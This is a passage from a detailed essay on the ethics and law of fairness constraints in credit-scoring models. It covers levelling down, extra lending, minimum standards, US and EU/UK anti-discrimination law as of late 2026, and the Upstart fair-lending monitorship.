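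The first lender could more easily justify lending more. Raising its approval rate in B from 40 to 80 percent would add 240 repaid loans and 160 defaults, so borrowers would gain overall if G is more than two thirds of D. A utilitarian would also count the lender's losses, which other borrowers may pay for through higher interest rates.

Reshuffling fails this test because it produces fewer repaid loans and more defaults. Levelling down also fails unless a default does more than seven times as much harm as a repaid loan does good. In that case, the loans it eliminates would do their borrowers more harm than good on average, so the lender should stop making them regardless of the effect on the gap.

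### Priority to the worst off

Some philosophers think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off. This seems to favour extra lending, which directs loans to the disadvantaged group, but the 112 people who default may end up worst off. If their losses count double, a repaid loan has to do 4.7 times as much good as a default does harm to justify the extra lending. But a creditworthy person whom every lender refuses may be worse off than someone who defaults on a small debt, and in that case the benefit of lending to the refused person should get the extra weight.

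A stricter version, called maximin, is to choose the policy that is best for the worst-off people. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, suggest measuring the expected welfare of the worst-off 5 percent, so that the result doesn't depend on one unlucky person. This measure works poorly for the second lender. A fifth of applicants in B default even under its baseline model, so the worst-off 5 percent could be just as badly off however many defaults the lender adds.

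Levelling down makes A worse off without benefiting B. Giving priority to the worst off reduces the weight of A's losses, but B gains nothing that could outweigh them. Strict maximin doesn't rule out levelling down if the worst-off people are all in B, because they do equally well either way. The usual refinement breaks such ties by how well the next worst off do, which rules it out.

### Equality as a value in itself

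An egalitarian may think that inequality is bad in itself, even when reducing it helps nobody. The philosopher Derek Parfit's levelling-down objection is that this view implies there is something good about making some people worse off for no one's benefit. As Hertweck and colleagues note, G. A. Cohen and Larry Temkin accept that implication. They think equality is the best account of what justice is, but that justice has to compromise with other values. Someone who agrees with them can say that levelling down makes the lender fairer in one respect but is still wrong, because it denies loans to 350 people who would have repaid them.

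Whether the trade-off can be justified also depends on which outcome the lender equalizes. Extra lending equalizes approval rates at 96 percent but widens the gap in defaults. Of every 1,000 applicants, the number who get a loan and default on it is 130 in A, while in B it rises from 200 to 312.

Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022), in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?*, argue that a lender enforcing demographic parity assumes the groups deserve loans equally, regardless of who would repay. A loan harms a borrower who defaults, so equal approval rates are a poor measure of equal benefit, and a lender that aims for them can harm the people it wants to protect.

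*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests a way to keep equality while ruling out levelling down. The lender would have to give each group the same average benefit without leaving any group worse off than it would be with no constraint. Sometimes no policy can meet both conditions. If we measure benefit by the credit-score changes used earlier, group A gains 44 points on average under the first lender's baseline, and no choice of whom to approve can raise group B's average above 22.5, so the lender can equalize the averages only by making A worse off.

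### Correcting past exclusion

Another argument for accepting more mistakes is historical. Caro and colleagues point out that the descendants of people harmed by federally sanctioned redlining have less wealth than their peers. If a group is less creditworthy today because lenders and governments shut out its members in the past, it seems unfair to refuse them again for being less creditworthy.

How far past exclusion justifies extra approvals depends on what it changed. Weerts and colleagues distinguish biased measurements from unjust differences in people's actual circumstances. Suppose clerks enforced repayment deadlines less strictly for men than for women. Women would then have more late payments on file without being any less reliable, and approving more of them would correct past mistakes.

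If exclusion instead left people with lower savings, they really are less likely to repay. In the extra-lending case, 70 percent of the new borrowers default, so the people the policy should compensate bear much of its cost. Grants, subsidized interest or debt forgiveness would move that cost to the lender or the state.

Caro and colleagues propose protections of this kind for small trials in which lenders approve refused applicants at random. Regulators could bar lenders from reporting defaults on these loans to credit bureaus and from pursuing the unpaid balances. D would then be small, and extra lending would be much easier to defend. Such protections could not make reshuffling or levelling down a remedy for exclusion, because neither gives the excluded group more credit.

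### The claim to be judged accurately

Caro and colleagues imagine a lender that uses highly accurate risk scores for one group and coin flips for another, and approves half of each. The approval rates are equal, but the second group's access to credit depends on luck. Reshuffling is a milder version of this, because it turns away strong applicants in favour of weaker ones for reasons unrelated to repayment. Those turned away still have a complaint, whatever the average result for their group.

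An applicant can plausibly demand that the lender use the information it has and take as much care over one group as over another. The 350 creditworthy people refused under levelling down can also complain that the lender failed to do this, even though they belong to the better-off group. But no applicant can reasonably demand a correct decision, since no lender can foresee every default.

Whether extra lending can be justified is less clear. The 112 people who default asked for a loan and got one. An adult might reasonably accept a 30 percent chance of repaying, and refusing them the loan can look paternalistic. But this argument holds only if borrowers know the odds, and usually only the lender has the estimate. Many people will assume that approval means they can afford the loan.

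### Minimum standards instead of equal rates

Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that developers of fair machine learning have adopted strict egalitarianism by default, because their fairness metrics reflect only the gap between groups. In their view, researchers have rarely made the moral case for accepting levelling down to achieve equality.

They propose "levelling up" instead, by setting a minimum rate that the model must achieve for every group. This resembles the philosophical view that what matters is whether everyone has enough. Hertweck and colleagues give an example of why having enough can matter more than having equal shares. Ten people each need five units of food or medicine to survive, but there are only forty units. If the units were shared equally, each person would get four and everyone would die, whereas giving five units each to eight people could save those eight.

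In the worked example, the first lender approves 87 percent of the people in A who would repay but 55 percent of those in B. Suppose it had to approve at least 75 percent of the people who would repay in each group. It would keep its approvals in A unchanged and approve about 193 more people in B, of whom 135 would repay and 58 would default. Levelling down would no longer help it comply.

However, the minimum has to apply to the right measure, and Hertweck and colleagues object that "levelling up" does not specify which measure that is. Mittelstadt and colleagues count refusal among the harms of lending decisions, but not default. A lender could meet any minimum approval rate for repayers by approving everyone, including applicants who would default.

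A second minimum could protect borrowers from loans they cannot repay. If the first lender also had to refuse at least 80 percent of the people in each group who would default, it could approve only about 64 percent of B's repayers, so it could not meet both minimums with its current information. It would need better data, or someone would have to decide which minimum to lower.

#### Scarce credit

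One serious reply to the levelling-down objection is that a loss to the better-off group can help the other group when both compete for the same loans. If the first lender had money for only 1,200 loans, it could approve 60 percent of each group by moving 200 loans from A to B. A would lose 170 repaid loans and B would gain 140, with 30 more defaults overall. If a default does half as much harm as a repaid loan does good, B gains the equivalent of 110 repaid loans and A loses 155. Anyone who weights benefits to B more than about 1.4 times as heavily as benefits to A should favour the move.

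This is a good argument for redistribution, but it doesn't justify a loss that benefits no one. It also applies only when credit is limited. Weerts and colleagues assume a limit when they discuss choosing candidates for job interviews, but not when they discuss lending, where the lender mainly has to manage its overall risk. Even if credit isn't limited, the two groups could still compete for houses. If A's easier access to mortgages raises house prices in areas where B's members want to buy, restricting A's borrowing might help them, but that claim would need evidence.

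#### Status

The other reply is that access to credit affects a person's standing as well as their finances. If lenders refuse a group twice as often as others, people inside and outside the group may come to see its members as less trustworthy. Equal treatment could then be worth something to the members even if none of them gets an additional loan.

But it is hard to see how refusing creditworthy people in A shows respect for people in B. Mittelstadt and colleagues count stigma and lost solidarity among the harms that levelling down can cause, since people who are refused loans may blame the group the refusals were meant to help. Hertweck and colleagues add that it seems unreasonable to impose a fairness rule that may worsen every group's prospects, especially when the groups reject it. The status argument therefore needs evidence that people in B would value this kind of equality.

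### An exchange rate between approvals and accuracy

Caro and colleagues accept that equal approval rates and equal accuracy both matter, and propose that regulators decide explicitly how to trade one for the other. They call accuracy "validity" and measure it as the lender's approval rate among applicants who would repay.

One simulation, designed to show that the two aims can conflict, covered 500,000 people, 10 percent of them in a minority group. A lender had to decide whether to add a new variable, such as a history of utility payments, to its credit model. The simulation used 81 versions of the variable, combining three averages and three spreads for each group.

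In the version they describe in detail, the old model approved 49.4 percent of minority applicants and 49.5 percent of the minority applicants who would repay, so for them it was no better than a coin flip. The new variable had these effects:

| | Minority, before | Minority, after | Others, before | Others, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 49.4% | 43.3% | 55.2% | 53.4% |
| Repayers refused | 50.5% | 12.7% | 43.8% | 41.1% |

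The approval gap widened from 5.8 to 10.1 points, so a regulator who looked only at approvals would object. But the new model refused far fewer creditworthy minority applicants. It must also have approved far fewer minority applicants who would default, since total approvals fell.

Their proposed rule is:

α × approval gap + β × validity gap ≤ A

The regulator chooses α and β, which set how much each gap counts, and A, the total it will tolerate. It could set A at the lender's current total, so that existing models remain acceptable. In the graph of this trade-off, a lender may widen the approval gap by 0.49 points for every point by which it improves minority validity relative to everyone else's, though the 0.49 is only illustrative.

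The graph shows the new variable as a 35.1-point gain for the minority, but the formula counts the same change as a larger disparity because it measures only the size of the gap, not which group it favours. That gap grew from 6.7 to 28.4 points, now in the minority's favour. With A set at the old level, no exchange rate would make the new model acceptable, because both gaps widened. The regulator would be blocking a model that refuses fewer applicants who would repay in both groups because one group gained more, which is a form of levelling down. A workable rule would have to specify whether an advantage for the disadvantaged group counts as a disparity.

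The rule would also not count the harm in the extra-lending case. When the second lender raises approvals in B to 96 percent, the approval gap disappears, and the lender approves 98 percent of B's repayers, up from 91 percent and close to A's 99 percent. Both terms improve, although 112 more people default. Caro and colleagues acknowledge that validity could instead measure how well a lender avoids approving people who will default. A regulator concerned about borrowers would need both versions.

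#### What the simulation can establish

The simulation proves that the conflict can happen and shows that it should be expected when a new variable is closely related to group membership and also predicts default well within the minority group. It cannot show how often real variables meet both conditions. The code gives the new factor about 91 percent of the weight in determining whether minority applicants default, and about 1 percent for everyone else. Its settings also imply that, in every version, nearly half or more of the minority group would default, compared with about 4 percent of other applicants. With different settings, more or fewer of the 81 variables would have shown a conflict.

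By contrast, more precise scores raised minority approvals in Blattner and Nelson's simulation, which used estimates from real credit files. A regulator would need to test the actual variables on real applicants before deciding how much accuracy to trade for fairness.

### Members whom the average hides

All of these positions are harder to apply to individuals than to groups. Hertweck and colleagues describe a bank clerk who decides every application by tossing a coin. With enough applicants, both groups have the same approval rate and neither faces bias, but the outcome is unfair among the people who could repay because half of them are refused loans. They conclude that a group measure can detect whether mistakes fall more heavily on one group, but cannot show that the distribution among individuals is just.

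Averages can also hide how a lender treats whole subgroups. Caro and colleagues repeat an example in which a lender approves only Black men and white women. If the four combinations of race and sex are equally common, the lender approves half the applicants of each race and half of each sex, but no Black women. Checking every combination would reveal this, but each added characteristic makes the subgroups smaller and their error rates harder to measure.

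A lender also can't easily compensate the people who lose. It could forgive the debts of new borrowers who default, but it never learns which of the applicants it refused would have repaid. Caro and colleagues similarly point out that researchers can show that a group's credit scores contain more error without knowing which members' scores are too low.

### Who should choose

Lenders know their models best, but their interests differ from their applicants'. Levelling A down costs the first lender less than raising B to parity, so if free to choose, it has a financial reason to pick the option that helps nobody. It also has no reason to count the harm a refusal does to someone who never becomes a customer.

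A regulator can count those harms and apply one standard to every lender. Caro and colleagues argue that a published exchange rate would also let lenders know in advance which models are acceptable, and so encourage them to try new data. Bambauer and Zarsky (2025), however, warn that regulators who try to define AI fairness, or to harmonize its many definitions, are setting a "fairness trap". The mismatch between Caro and colleagues' graph and formula shows how easily a precise rule can forbid something its designers wanted to allow.

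Borrowers have the strongest claim to decide how bad a default is compared with a refusal, because they live with the consequences of both. But members of a group will not all agree, because someone with a 0.7 chance of repaying has more to gain from extra lending than someone with a 0.3 chance. People whom lenders have always refused may never be asked, and a vote within the group could let a majority accept serious harm to a few.

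Several parties could share the decision. Regulators could forbid reshuffling and levelling down wherever a lender has a practical alternative, since both are unacceptable under almost every position above. Borrowers and people who have been refused loans could advise on how to weigh defaults against refusals for each type of loan. A lender that approves someone only because of a constraint could tell them, before they sign, how likely it thinks they are to repay.

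## What the law requires and permits

A fairness constraint can be illegal even when a lender has good moral reasons for using it. In the United States, the ban on disparate treatment stops lenders from treating applicants differently because of race, which rules out the simplest ways of closing a gap in approvals. But disparate impact doctrine gives lenders a reason to close the gap, since it makes some neutral policies unlawful because of their effects. During 2026, federal agencies largely stopped applying disparate impact to lending, but claimants can still rely on it for home loans and under some state laws.

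### Race as an input or a separate cutoff

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids creditors to discriminate on the basis of race, sex, age and several other traits in any aspect of a credit transaction. Regulation B, which implements the Act, generally bars lenders from considering race. A lender therefore breaks the law if its model takes race as an input or uses a different cutoff for each racial group.

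In the earlier worked example, the lender with a cutoff of 0.8 reached demographic parity by approving people in group B whose chance of repaying was 0.7 or 0.5, while still refusing people in group A with the same chances. If A and B are racial groups, those people in A have a claim of disparate treatment, and the lender's wish to help B is not a defence. Hardt and colleagues' method for equalized odds has the same problem, because the lender must know each applicant's group when it makes the decision.

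Regulation B is more flexible about age. A statistically sound scoring system may use it, provided that being 62 or older never counts against an applicant. Moldovan and Kozodoi et al. tested their methods on borrowers under 25, so a US lender would probably face fewer legal obstacles repeating those experiments than running them with race instead of age.

Until July 2026, a for-profit lender could lawfully favour a racial group through a special purpose credit program. ECOA exempts these programs from its general ban so that lenders can reach people who would otherwise go without credit. Amendments to Regulation B removed race, colour, national origin and sex from the permitted eligibility criteria, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a law firm's summary. A program based on another protected trait, such as age or religion, needs evidence that, without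 the program, each participant would be refused credit because of that trait. The amendments do not affect nonprofit programs.

### Race in training or model selection

Courts have not settled whether a lender may use race while building a model and then leave it out of the finished one.

The argument in favour is that the finished model gives the same score to any two applicants with the same recorded features, whatever their race. *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), a Supreme Court case about employment, offers some support. The Court held that New Haven had discriminated by discarding the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because the top scorers were mostly white. But it also accepted that an employer may consider race before giving a test, in order to design one that is fair to everyone. A lender that compares several models before using any of them on applicants can argue that it is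 designing a test rather than discarding results.

The counterargument is that the lender still changes its loan decisions because of race. For example, Agarwal and colleagues' method rewards approvals in one group and penalizes them in the other.

The amended Regulation B strengthens this objection. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, an analysis by the National Consumer Law Center, which campaigns for borrowers' rights, reproduces the new official commentary. Under that commentary, neutral criteria are now unlawful if they act as proxies for a protected trait and the lender designed or applied them "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" on the basis of that trait. The word "advantaging" matters because a fairness constraint is meant to help a group.

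The earlier example of a group-blind model that favoured applicants from one district closely fits this description. An applicant from elsewhere whose score fell below the cutoff as a result could argue that the lender refused them because of a racial proxy. That applicant might belong to B, the group the constraint was meant to help.

Choosing among finished models is probably safer. If a lender trains 100 models without race and several perform equally well, it can defend any of them, including the one with the smallest gap, on performance alone. The defence weakens if the lender accepts worse predictions to get a smaller gap, because race then becomes the main explanation for its choice. Motive also matters for lower cutoffs in poorer neighbourhoods, which Meursault and colleagues tested. A lender that adopts them to reach low-income borrowers is in a stronger position than one that adopts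 them to raise Black approvals.

Disparate treatment law never requires a lender to narrow a gap between groups. It may allow a group-blind model that narrows the gap, even if the model misjudges more minority applicants, but people of any race who lose a loan because of the constraint could challenge it.

### The three steps of a disparate impact claim

Disparate impact doctrine comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), another employment case, and Regulation B recognized it for credit from 1977 until July 2026 under the name "effects test". A claim has three steps:

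1. The claimant shows that a neutral policy, such as a credit model, has a disproportionately negative effect on a protected group.
2. The lender shows that the policy meets a legitimate business need.
3. The claimant shows that a less discriminatory alternative would meet the need as well.

The old commentary on Regulation B, which NCLC also reproduces, allowed a policy with unequal effects if it met a need that "cannot reasonably be achieved as well by means that are less disparate". The third step therefore compares policies by how well they meet the lender's need and how large a disparity they cause. Accuracy for the protected group matters only to the extent that it affects the lender's results.

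Suppose the lender with a cutoff of 0.5 has 9,000 applicants in A and 1,000 in B. It gains one unit on a repaid loan and loses one on a default. Its model approves 96 percent of A and 80 percent of B, an adverse impact ratio of 0.83. As a rule of thumb, US agencies that enforce employment law treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Credit law has no fixed threshold, so a claimant might still pass the first step.

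The claimant then proposes another model that approves 96 percent of applicants in B. This adds 48 repaid loans and 112 defaults, which costs the lender 64 units. But the new model is also more accurate in A, where it refuses 64 more people who would have defaulted, saving the lender 64 units.

| | Current model | Proposed alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate in A | 96% | 95.3% |
| Approval rate in B | 80% | 96% |
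| Change in total profit | – | 0 |
| Change in overall accuracy | – | 0 |
| Change in accuracy for B | – | −6.4 points |

On these figures, the alternative meets the lender's need equally well and removes the disparity, so the claimant should win. The lender would then have to adopt either a model that misjudges more people in group B or one that narrows the gap another way. It could try to avoid this by defining its business need as accurate lending to every group, but the doctrine doesn't require that, and a lender with little at stake in group B may not try.

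Few less discriminatory models match the results of the lender's own model exactly, and disparate impact doctrine has no agreed figure for how much performance a lender must give up to use one. This was the point in dispute when independent reviewers examined the online lender Upstart.

The first step also usually concerns approval rates, so a lender may never face a claim over a model that approves both groups equally often but predicts less accurately for one of them. A claimant could instead define the negative effect as refusals of creditworthy people, but the selective labels problem would make such refusals hard to prove.

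Other laws limit the bad loans a lender can make to satisfy a fairness constraint. Federal law requires mortgage lenders to make a reasonable, good-faith judgement that the borrower can repay. NCLC notes that borrowers can still sue over reverse redlining, in which a lender targets a protected group with unfair or predatory loans. If a lender uses a constraint to deliberately raise minority approvals for an expensive loan, and many of those borrowers default, the constraint could become evidence in such a case.

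A lender must also give refused applicants specific reasons, a duty that the 2026 amendments did not change. This is a problem for methods that approve some applicants at random, because the true reason for a refusal may be chance.

### The 2026 change to Regulation B

On 22 April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, published a final rule that removes the effects test from the regulation. *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) took effect on 21 July and replaces the old wording with a statement that ECOA does not provide for the test. The CFPB had received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted its proposal unchanged.

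The rule rests mainly on ECOA's wording. In *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Supreme Court decided that an anti-discrimination law covers disparate impact when its text refers to the consequences of actions as well as motives, and when that reading fits the law's purpose. The employment statute in *Griggs*, for instance, forbids practices that "adversely affect" a worker's status because of race. ECOA forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and has no similar phrase about effects.

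The main evidence that ECOA allows disparate impact claims is historical. When Congress extended ECOA to race in 1976, a Senate report said that courts and agencies could look at the effects of a creditor's practices, and named *Griggs* as a guide. The CFPB acknowledges the report but gives the statute's text more weight. NCLC replies that regulators accepted disparate impact claims for five decades, and that Congress amended the Act several times without objecting. The Supreme Court has never decided the question for ECOA. Consumer Finance Monitor, a legal blog, predicts that it eventually will, and says the Court's conservative majority may well agree with the CFPB.

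The CFPB also worried that the threat of disparate impact claims would lead lenders to take race into account when designing their policies. This concern applies to fairness constraints because developers normally need actual or estimated race to impose them. The rule removes a federal reason to narrow approval gaps, and its commentary on proxies makes some ways of narrowing them riskier.

#### Other federal agencies

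The change carries out Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed in April 2025. The order makes it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". It binds federal agencies, but it cannot repeal a statute or stop private claimants from suing.

Other agencies have taken the same course. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, removed disparate impact from its guidance and postponed fair lending examinations, according to Cooley. Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission ended its enforcement of disparate impact claims in August 2026.

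#### The lawsuits

Two lawsuits seek to overturn the new rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance filed the earlier one, *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), in the federal district court in Washington, DC, on 27 May. Its co-plaintiffs are the community group Rise Economy and two companies that test models for discrimination, BLDS and SolasAI. The plaintiffs argue that the CFPB exceeded its authority and that ECOA does cover disparate impact.

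The rule remains in force because the plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend it while the case continues. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that both sides have agreed to seek a decision without a trial. The judge has set a deadline of 12 January 2027 for the last written argument.

The National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed the other case in federal court in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). They challenge the end of disparate impact liability, the limits on special purpose credit programs and the narrowing of the ban on discouraging people from applying. Appeals from the two courts go to different circuits, so the cases could produce conflicting rulings.

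The current rule may not last. If the plaintiffs win, the old effects test returns, and that test does not address accuracy for minority applicants. ECOA protects a lender that follows an official regulation in good faith, even if a court later strikes the regulation down, but only against claims under ECOA. The lender could still face the same complaint under another law.

### Home loans and the Fair Housing Act

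The Fair Housing Act applies to mortgages, home-equity loans and home-improvement loans. Disparate impact claims remain available under it because the Supreme Court recognized them in *Inclusive Communities*. The Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed in January 2026 to repeal its own disparate impact regulation, but an agency cannot overrule the Court.

| Law | Credit covered | Disparate impact claims, December 2026 |
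|---|---|---|
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Consumer and business credit | Regulation B rejects them; two lawsuits challenge this |
| Fair Housing Act | Home loans | Available |
| Civil rights statutes on contracts and property (sections 1981 and 1982) | Contracts, including loans, and property | Unavailable; claimants must prove intent |
| State laws | Varies | Available in some states |

The Court also required claimants in *Inclusive Communities* to show that a particular policy caused the disparity, and statistics alone are not enough. It warned that remedies with racial targets or quotas could raise constitutional problems, so a court would be more likely to order a mortgage lender to replace a model or drop an input than to impose demographic parity.

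The Fair Housing Act can require a mortgage lender to switch to a model with a smaller gap between groups, even if that model makes more mistakes about minority borrowers. A lender that switches voluntarily must avoid using race in a way that would count as disparate treatment under the Act.

### State enforcement

#### Massachusetts and Earnest

Massachusetts has used its consumer protection law against a lender's model. In July 2025, Earnest Operations agreed to pay $2.5 million and change its practices, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). Earnest denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing.

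According to the office's settlement document, the *Assurance of Discontinuance*, Earnest's model for refinancing student loans used the Cohort Default Rate, the average rate at which former students of a given college default, until September 2017. The state alleged that this input made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to be refused or offered worse terms. It also alleged that Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact, and that it built a later model to reproduce decisions from an earlier process that relied on arbitrary human choices.

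The settlement bars Earnest from using the Cohort Default Rate or a college's rank in any model. It also requires the company to:

- test its models for fair lending problems every year, and again after events such as a model update or a credible complaint from an employee;
- keep an inventory of its models, including the data used to train and test each one and its fair lending results;
- record the inputs, prediction and decision for each application, along with the repayment history of any resulting loan;
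- report to the state after an initial review, then every year for three years.

None of these terms sets a minimum accuracy for any group. Earnest could pass a test based on approval rates with a model that misjudges more Black applicants than before. If it could estimate borrowers' race well enough, it could use the repayment records to count false approvals by group, but not false refusals.

Removing the Cohort Default Rate could raise or lower accuracy. A college's default rate may help predict repayment, but it also counts against a reliable borrower who went to a college where many others defaulted. The settlement does not require Earnest to find out which effect is larger.

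In this case, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that using the Cohort Default Rate violated ECOA and was also an unfair practice under state law. The 2026 federal rule weakens the first claim, but a state can still bring the second whatever Regulation B provides.

#### California and other states

California has responded to the federal retreat by requiring regular fair lending examinations. McNamara (2026) reported in *California fair lending, condo bills force lenders to adjust* that Governor Gavin Newsom had signed the California Fair Lending Examination Act. The state recorded it as law on 30 September 2026, and under California's usual timetable it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

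*AB 801* (CalMatters, 2026) requires the state's financial regulator to examine mortgage lenders, as well as state-supervised banks and credit unions that do enough mortgage lending, at least once every four years for compliance with federal and state discrimination laws. The regulator can examine a bank or credit union less often if its last examination showed full compliance. The findings are confidential, but the regulator may share them with law enforcement and other agencies.

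An earlier draft of AB 801 relied on the Unruh Civil Rights Act for its disparate impact standard. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 801 (Bonta)* (2026) points out that this Act covers only intentional discrimination. Legislators therefore added the state's Fair Employment and Housing Act, which also covers discriminatory effects. The regulator must ensure that banks and credit unions correct any such effect that is "not attributable to a legitimate business interest".

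Like the federal effects test, this standard concerns the lender's interests. An examiner could object to an approval gap but would have no legal reason to ask whether the lender's way of closing it led to more defaults among minority borrowers. The Greenlining Institute, which sponsored the bill, argued that existing protections mean little if nobody checks compliance. Bankers' associations objected that the examinations would duplicate existing ones and raise costs for borrowers.

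According to NCLC, Illinois, New Jersey and New York also have strong laws against credit discrimination, and Maryland added protection against discriminatory effects to its fair housing law in May 2026. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that a disparate impact may be unlawful there. A lender that operates nationally may therefore need to keep looking for less discriminatory models, even for credit cards and personal loans.

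### The European Union

EU law comes closer to regulating accuracy for each group. The AI Act of 2024 classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. The company that develops such a system, which may be the lender itself, then has several duties:

- Its training and test data must be relevant and "sufficiently representative", with suitable statistical properties for the groups on whom lenders will use the system.
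- It must look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, take steps to reduce them, and identify gaps in the data.
- The system must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, and the technical documentation must cover accuracy for specific groups.

A developer that tests only on past loans would have to treat the missing outcomes for refused applicants as a gap in the data. The duty to document accuracy by group could also reveal losses of accuracy that do not show in an overall figure. But the Act does not define "appropriate" accuracy, set a minimum for each group or require any of the fairness criteria. A model that narrows an approval gap while misjudging more minority applicants could comply if the developer had documented the lost accuracy and could justify it.

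Developers cannot correct a racial bias without data on race, but EU data protection law normally restricts the use of such data. The AI Act allows it when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias in a high-risk system, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough. The developer must secure the data, keep it from other parties and delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends. This appears to allow race data in training and testing, but it does not permit a lender to set a separate cutoff for each racial group.

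The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these high-risk duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for credit scoring. The date that applies to a lender depends on the Act's current text.

#### Indirect discrimination

Europe's counterpart to disparate impact is indirect discrimination. The Race Equality Directive of 2000 prohibits it in services available to the public, and a 2004 directive does the same for sex. A neutral practice is unlawful if it puts people of one racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless it has a legitimate aim and the means are "appropriate and necessary".

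Under this test, courts can give more weight to the harm applicants suffer than they can under the US one. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company had placed its meters six or seven metres above the ground in a mainly Roma district to prevent tampering. The EU's Court of Justice held that, even if no other measure would work as well, the national court must ask whether the disadvantage to residents was disproportionate to the company's aim. A creditworthy minority applicant could use similar reasoning against a model that often misjudges people like them, whether or not the lender had a more profitable alternative.

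Openly favouring one racial group would usually be direct discrimination, which a lender cannot justify by its business needs. The directive lets EU countries adopt measures to compensate for past disadvantage, so whether a lender could legally use a separate cutoff for that group would depend on national law.

#### Loans that borrowers are unlikely to repay

EU consumer credit law separately limits extra lending. Under a 2023 directive, whose rules apply from 20 November 2026, a lender may grant consumer credit only if its assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to repay as agreed. The assessment must not use data on race or ethnic origin. An older directive sets a similar repayment condition for mortgages.

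The lender with a cutoff of 0.5 reached parity by approving people with a 0.3 chance of repaying, and it would have great difficulty calling those borrowers likely to repay. EU law is therefore stricter than US law on constraints that work by approving people who will probably default, but it does not prevent a lender from changing which applicants it approves among those likely to repay. A model that does this could be challenged mainly as indirect discrimination, and the claimant would need evidence that the model's mistakes put a protected group at a disadvantage.

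### The United Kingdom

The Equality Act 2010 applies a similar test to lenders in Great Britain. A policy that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Courts weigh the harm to the group against the lender's need, so a high error rate for minority applicants could count against a model even if it narrowed the approval gap.

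Lowering the cutoff for one racial group would ordinarily be direct discrimination against the applicants who face the higher one. However, the Act allows proportionate "positive action" to help a group overcome a disadvantage connected with a protected trait. A lender might rely on this to advertise or offer financial advice to the group, but a lower credit standard would be much harder to defend as proportionate, particularly if many of the extra borrowers defaulted. UK financial rules also require lenders to assess whether a borrower can afford the repayments, even when they use a fairness constraint.

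## How a lender can decide whether to deploy

Few lenders publish how they decide whether to use a constrained model they have built. The best-documented case is Upstart, an online platform whose model approves and prices personal loans from partner banks. From 2020 to 2024 the law firm Relman Colfax monitored the model for discrimination. The firm found an alternative model that would probably have narrowed the approval gap with little loss of accuracy, but it and Upstart could not agree on how much accuracy a lender should have to give up.

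### The Upstart monitorship

In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, argued that lenders such as Upstart charged applicants more if they had attended colleges that mainly serve minority students. Upstart disputed this, but in December it agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to let Relman Colfax test its model. According to American Banker's *In AI-based lending, is there an accuracy vs. fairness tradeoff?*, Upstart paid for the testing. Before the testing began, Upstart switched from grouping colleges by their students' admission-test scores to grouping them by graduates' incomes. It also adjusted those incomes so that colleges with mostly minority students had the same average as the rest.

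Upstart's model predicts each applicant's chances of defaulting and of repaying early. The platform turns these predictions into an interest rate and refuses the applicant if the rate is above the maximum at every eligible bank. Relman Colfax found that the adverse impact ratio for Black applicants relative to white applicants was below 0.90 in the first and third quarters of 2021. Upstart's own ratios for early 2022 were also below 0.90.

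The monitor used 0.90 as its threshold for action, rather than the 0.80 common in employment cases, because a developer can change an automated model and measure the result fairly easily. Relman Colfax also argued that a threshold keeps a trivial loss for one group from blocking a large gain for another. In its hypothetical example, an alternative model raises the ratio for Black applicants from 0.68 to 0.88 but lowers the ratio for women from 0.99 to 0.98, a decline that could rule out the alternative if there were no threshold.

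The monitor then tried many combinations of inputs and model settings. In its third report, it focused on two alternatives, Model 2 and Model 4. Both would have raised the ratio for Black applicants, Model 4 to at least 0.90.

| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 4.8 points higher | 15.3 points higher |
| Applicants accepting a loan | +3.7% | +10.5% |
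| Expected profit for banks and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |
| Their annual rate of return | −0.45 percentage points | −1.27 percentage points |
| Prediction of default alone | About the same | Missed more defaulters but wrongly flagged fewer repayers |

The error points come from Upstart's own measure, which combines default and early repayment. Its details are confidential. The profit figures assume the baseline model's predictions are exactly right, so any disagreement with the baseline counts as a mistake by the alternative. The monitor also found signs that Upstart's model predicted too many defaults. If it did, the real loss of profit could be smaller.

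Upstart earns a fee on each accepted loan, so either alternative would have raised its immediate income but lowered its partners' expected profit. Partners who lose money can take their capital elsewhere. The monitor thought Upstart could probably have used Model 2, and would likely have recommended it, but Upstart updated its model before the analysis was complete. The monitor therefore recommended applying the same method to later versions.

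### Two tests of an acceptable loss

Upstart adopted most of the monitor's recommendations but rejected its test of whether an alternative performs well enough. The monitor's approach can be called a range test and Upstart's a difference test.

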